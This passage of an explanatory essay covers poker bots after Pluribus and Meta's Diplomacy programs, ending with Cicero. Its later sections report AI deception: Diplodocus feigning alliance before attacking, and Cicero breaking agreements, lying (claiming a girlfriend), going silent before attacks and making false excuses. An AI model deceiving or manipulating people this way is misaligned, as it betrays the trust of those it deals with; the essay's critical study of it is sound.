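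The licences also weaken the case for secrecy, because a company that worked on poker had rights to most of the code withheld from the public. Neither Carnegie Mellon nor Facebook described any plan to play online for money, and Scientific American reported that the start-ups might use the multiplayer program in services for business and military clients. Still, the public had to trust the firms' judgement about how to use the program.

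On balance, the risk to poker was a good reason to withhold a ready-to-use player, but a much weaker reason to withhold the numbers behind the main result.

### Bots that came before Pluribus

Commercial poker bots were already in use. *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) describes a group of mathematically gifted students in Siberia who built poker software and made large profits from it. Chellel said in a podcast interview that their program beat entries from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta in a computer poker contest in 2012 and 2013. The group first gave partners access in return for a share of their winnings and later sold the program to anyone who wanted it.

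This was at least six years before Pluribus. A contest against other programs doesn't show that the bots could beat elite professionals at a table of six, though David Gura, the podcast's host, calls them "unbeatable". To make money, a bot only has to beat its opponents by more than the site's fees, and most of those opponents are not elite professionals.

Chellel found that some poker clubs, which run private games online, invited bots in to keep tables busy when too few people were playing, a practice that withholding Pluribus's code could not prevent.

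The announcement of Pluribus may have done some harm even without the code, since investors and players could still worry about superhuman programs. IBTimes' *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the bank Morgan Stanley lowered its price targets for three gambling companies later that summer, as sites tried to keep bots out and a loss of players' confidence threatened the business.

### What sites have removed

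In January 2026 a video of a "bot farm" spread on social media. Card Player's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) reported that the video appeared to show more than 20 computers in one house, each playing on major poker sites. The bots also seemed to be sharing their private cards with one another, which is a large advantage even without a strategy as good as Pluribus's.

The footage was a few years old, so it is poor evidence of a new wave of bots in 2026. Card Player also describes the bots on poker sites as commercial descendants of the university programs, but it doesn't trace any of them to Pluribus or another research program.

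European Business Magazine, probably describing the same episode, reports that a post by Martin Zamani received more than 724,000 views, and that within hours an operator had banned 98 accounts and returned $156,446 to players, or about $1,600 per account. The magazine doesn't name the operator, which makes the figures hard to check.

A larger case followed in October 2026. In *AI Poker Bots* (2026), Patrickson wrote that players on the Two Plus Two forum had flagged 2,587 suspected bot accounts at the site QQPK, which had banned 724 accounts for automated play in its first sweep. Two days later another site, GGPoker, banned all third-party poker software. Patrickson writes for a website that earns commission when readers sign up to poker sites, so the website has a commercial interest in how safe those sites appear.

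These figures confirm that online poker has a bot problem, but they can't show whether it has grown since 2019. A site may ban more accounts because it has more bots, has become better at finding them, or has received complaints from customers. A suspected account may also belong to a human player.

### What anyone can obtain now

Companies now sell, in other forms, much of the knowledge that Brown and Sandholm might have released. Poker players study with solvers, programs that calculate a near-equilibrium strategy for a chosen situation. Card Player describes GTO Wizard AI, released in mid-2023, as a tool that lets users set details such as the players' ranges and how much money each has. In 2026 its developer also had a commercial agent that could play against one or more opponents.

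Poker sites generally let players study with a solver between sessions but forbid using one during play. Card Player reports that major sites have banned several well-known professionals for breaking this rule. A person who follows a program's advice can gain much the same unfair advantage as a bot, so the threat to online poker extends beyond fully automated play.

Writing a poker program has also become easier. In Husky Hold'em Bench, a 2025 test, language models write bots for six-player hold'em. The test shows that someone without the skill to program a six-player bot can now ask a model to write one. In 2019, the need for that skill was one of the main reasons withholding the code was effective. A high score on the test isn't evidence that a bot could beat professionals, though, because the test compares the models with one another.

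Free programs still seem to be weaker than commercial ones. PokerSkill, an open-source agent from May 2026, plays only two-player poker and loses to GTO Wizard. If free programs are still behind, a free copy of Pluribus could have been useful in 2019, at least to people who couldn't afford or build something similar. The comparison is indirect, though, because a two-player result is weak evidence about six-player games.

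Bots were common before Pluribus and still are, but nobody can tell from these events what releasing the code would have changed. A release might have led to many stronger bots, or sites might have used the code to train their staff and improve their defences. The spread of solvers and language models also makes it hard to isolate the effect of one program after 2019.

The most useful evidence would be a measure of how well the software behind the banned accounts played. If most of it was much weaker than Pluribus, withholding the code may have protected many players. If the best commercial bots were already as good as Pluribus, their owners had little to gain from a release. The reported figures count accounts and refunds but don't measure how well the bots played.

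## From Pluribus to Cicero, a program that negotiates

Pluribus did not address the large problem of negotiation, because poker gives players few chances to communicate and little to gain from cooperating. When the *Science* paper came out in 2019, Brown told Scientific American that he would "close the books on poker" and extend the work beyond it. His group at Facebook turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which players can hardly win without one another's help.

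### The game

Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit, either an army or a fleet, for each. A player who controls 18 centres wins. Every turn, players give each of their units one order: hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. All seven write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

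Before writing orders, the players negotiate privately in pairs, and their agreements are not binding. A supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so allies have to settle the details and then each judge whether the other will keep their word.

Many games end in a draw. A common scoring system then divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7, they get 66%, 23% and 11%. The total is fixed, as in poker, so the average score across all seven players is always one seventh, or 14.3%, but two allies can both gain at the expense of the other five.

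A Diplomacy player also has far more possible moves than a poker player, often more than 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of orders in a turn. The researchers began with no-press Diplomacy, in which players can communicate only through their moves.

### Search on top of human play

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a program called SearchBot. Like Pluribus, SearchBot has a blueprint and improves on it during play. But its blueprint is a neural network trained to imitate the moves of above-average players in a collection of 46,148 online games.

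On each turn, SearchBot uses the blueprint to list every player's most likely moves, usually five per unit. It then runs the same regret rule as Pluribus for all seven players at once. To value a combination of moves, it assumes that everyone follows the blueprint for another two or three rounds of movement, and then a second network estimates the final scores. Unlike in Pluribus, the players can't choose between continuation strategies at that point.

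SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy and scored 26.6% on average, with a standard error of 3.2 points. It ranked 17th of 901 rated players. Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play against six copies of a program at a time and look for weaknesses. The experts averaged 22.5% against the blueprint alone but 5.7% against SearchBot, which adds search to the blueprint. The sample was small, at 35 games per program, but the experts played SearchBot last, after they had practiced the most.

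The Lemonade Stand problem could have made this approach fail, because each copy of SearchBot computes its own equilibrium. In simulated games, however, the separately computed strategies were compatible. The shared model of human play may help, since every search starts from the same short list of plausible moves.

### Learning without human games

Pluribus had needed no human data, so an obvious next step was to try doing without it in Diplomacy. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA entirely through self-play. One network proposed moves and another estimated the value of positions. On each turn, DORA used regret to approximate an equilibrium among the proposed moves, and both networks learned from the result. DORA also slightly altered good moves, changing the orders of neighbouring units, to find moves that the first network had missed.

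In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA won 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players. Adjusting for luck lowered this to 78%.

With seven players, self-play training made DORA strong only among copies of itself. A single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs, but a single DORA scored only 11.0% against six SearchBots, below the 14.3% that equal players would average. When DORA was trained in two separate runs, one copy from either run scored between 3% and 8% against six from the other.

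This is the Lemonade Stand problem in a real game. Two allies can each have a sound plan, but if one supports an attack on Munich while the other attacks Berlin, the support is wasted. Each run of self-play had settled on its own conventions, and none of them matched what people do. The opponents in the seven-player tests were programs trained on human games, not people, so the evidence about human opponents is indirect. Still, it is good reason to doubt that the $144 poker method would work in games that depend on cooperation.

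### Staying close to human play

Imitation alone has the opposite fault: the program fits in with people but plays worse than the experts it copies. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that combines imitation with search. Each player looks for the strategy π that maximises

expected score − λ × Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)),

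where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the strategy departs from human play, and λ sets how much that departure costs. If Q(a) is the action's average value against the other players' strategies so far, the best choice is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose France can either support an English army or attack it. People in this position support 80% of the time and attack 20%. The attack has an expected score of 0.5 and the support 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the support gets a weight of 0.8 × e<sup>4</sup>, or 43.7, and the attack gets 0.2 × e<sup>5</sup>, or 29.7. Dividing each by their sum gives 60% for the support and 40% for the attack. With λ = 0.01, the attack gets more than 99.9%. With λ = 1, it gets 22%, close to the human rate. A move that people never make gets zero probability, however good it is.

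The values depend on what the other players do, so piKL applies the rule to every player, recalculates the values and repeats, averaging the strategies as it goes.

With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without the penalty and predicted people better. The gain in strength is less certain than the gain in prediction. When Jacob and colleagues mixed eight programs at random, piKL scored 32.9% and the best search without a penalty scored 31.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

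*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then added piKL to self-play. The resulting program, Diplodocus, models other players as staying close to human habits but uses a lower λ for its own moves. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

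Diplodocus could also mislead people without words. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, described one game to Dharna, Lu and colleagues for *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Diplodocus repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it, which players read as an offer of alliance. When he began cooperating and left himself a little exposed, the program attacked at once.

### How Cicero plans and talks

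Cicero plays the full game, including the negotiation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, combined piKL with a language model. The program updates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and the process has five steps:

1. A network trained on human games predicts the moves of each player from the board and from Cicero's conversation with that player.
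2. piKL revises the predictions to take account of what would benefit each player, and Cicero chooses its own best reply.
3. Cicero sets its "intents", which are the moves it plans to make and the moves it wants from the player it is writing to. It considers only moves that the other player would benefit from or is likely to make, then picks the one that is best for Cicero.
4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes several candidate messages that fit these intents.
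5. Filters discard messages that are nonsense, contradict the intents or would lower Cicero's expected score.

The second step guards against a weakness of pure imitation. Meta (2022) gives the example of a player who tells Cicero he is glad it agreed to leave Paris. In human games, such messages usually follow a real agreement, so a program that only imitated people might leave Paris even if that were a blunder. piKL also takes the move's value into account.

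In one test position, Cicero played France and had offered to end a fight with England. If England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and it withdrew its own fleet. If England's reply was hostile, Cicero kept its armies on the coast and attacked. If England agreed only on condition that Cicero leave two provinces, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies where they were.

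The researchers trained the language model on 40,408 games containing about 12.9 million messages. They labelled each message with the moves that the sender and recipient would probably have made if the conversation had ended there. The model that produced these labels was trained on exchanges in which players did not seem to be lying. From the labelled messages, the language model learned to write messages that match a given set of moves, which the planner supplies during a game. Experts judged 93% of the language model's messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version that was given neither the planned moves nor the board.

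### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games and sent 5,277 messages in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

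Meta announced that Cicero scored more than double the human average. This is true but flattering, because the scores in each game add up to 100%, so every point Cicero gained lowered its opponents' average. Its score was 1.8 times the equal share of 14.3%. If Cicero's results varied as much from game to game as SearchBot's, the standard error over 40 games would be about 5.5 points, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. Bakhtin and colleagues call the result "human-level" and do not claim that Cicero is superhuman.

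The opponents did not know they were playing a program. The website had told users that it took part in AI research, but the researchers did not reveal which accounts were Cicero's until afterwards. One player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game. The researchers suspect that time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, since people in a hurry also contradict themselves.

### What carried over from Pluribus

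Brown co-wrote all five of these Diplomacy papers, while Sandholm wrote none. Gabriele Farina, who worked out the theory behind piKL, was at Carnegie Mellon at the time. The main ideas carried over from Pluribus were self-play, learning from regret and searching for a better strategy during play. Like Pluribus, Cicero looks only a short way ahead and estimates the value of the position it reaches, but it uses a neural network to make the estimates.

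The programs differ most in how they treat other players. Pluribus modelled its opponents as acting the way it would in their place. Cicero predicts what people will do, which requires data from human games, and it can change their behaviour by sending them messages. Its self-play also stays close to human habits, because DORA had shown the problems with self-play that drifts from them.

### Whether Cicero deceived people

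Bakhtin and colleagues say they made Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful", even though lying is common in Diplomacy. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, disputes this, saying that Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep, broke agreements and told outright lies. In one message, Cicero claimed to have a girlfriend, which may have made the other player trust it more.

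Cicero's design explains how this could happen. Its intents for the current turn come from its plan, but those for later turns come from a model that imitates people, so a promise about a later turn need not match any plan. Cicero can also change its plan after sending a message. In a test, the filter caught only 65% of messages that contradicted the intents. The intents also cover only moves on the board, so they don't constrain what Cicero says about anything else, such as having a girlfriend.

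Zijlstra writes in *AI Finds A Way* that Cicero generally didn't lie about its moves, but it often stopped writing to a player it was about to attack, because the filters rejected every honest message as too damaging to its position. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time, an excuse it had probably picked up from human games. Players often believed it and went on cooperating.

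"Largely honest" therefore fairly describes Cicero's messages about its current orders, but is too generous for its conversation as a whole. The charge of premeditation is harder to sustain. The planner tied messages to Cicero's intended moves, so a false promise for the current turn was more likely a failure of that control than a planned lie, though it still misled the other player.

### Whether its negotiation mattered

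Meta said that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other humans. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) was less favourable. It compared the messages with the moves in two dozen games between people and Cicero, which included more than 200 hours of human play. It found that Cicero won most of the games but was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, and harder to persuade.

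In some games, the researchers stopped Cicero from sending messages, and in others they let it send only basic strategic information. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* reports that neither restriction changed its score significantly. With so few games, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect, but the result suggests that Cicero won mainly through its choice of moves, the part of the program closest to Pluribus. The 2024 researchers conclude that mastering Diplomacy would require a program to keep its words consistent with its actions and use conversation to persuade.

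Bakhtin and colleagues had acknowledged part of this in 2022. Cicero modeled only how a conversation would affect the current turn, not how it might change a relationship over the rest of the game. It also had no way to plan when to ask a question, reveal information or explain a move.

### The release of the code

Meta released Cicero's code as open source when it announced the program in November 2022, but researchers had to submit a proposal to get access to the game data. It was reasonable to release Cicero's code and withhold Pluribus's, because people can't use a Diplomacy program to win money at online poker. A program that negotiates towards a goal has other possible misuses, though, which the Cicero team discussed in the paper's supplement. Other researchers have since built on the program. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), for example, uses Cicero's estimates of value to detect proposals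 that are likely to be deceptive.
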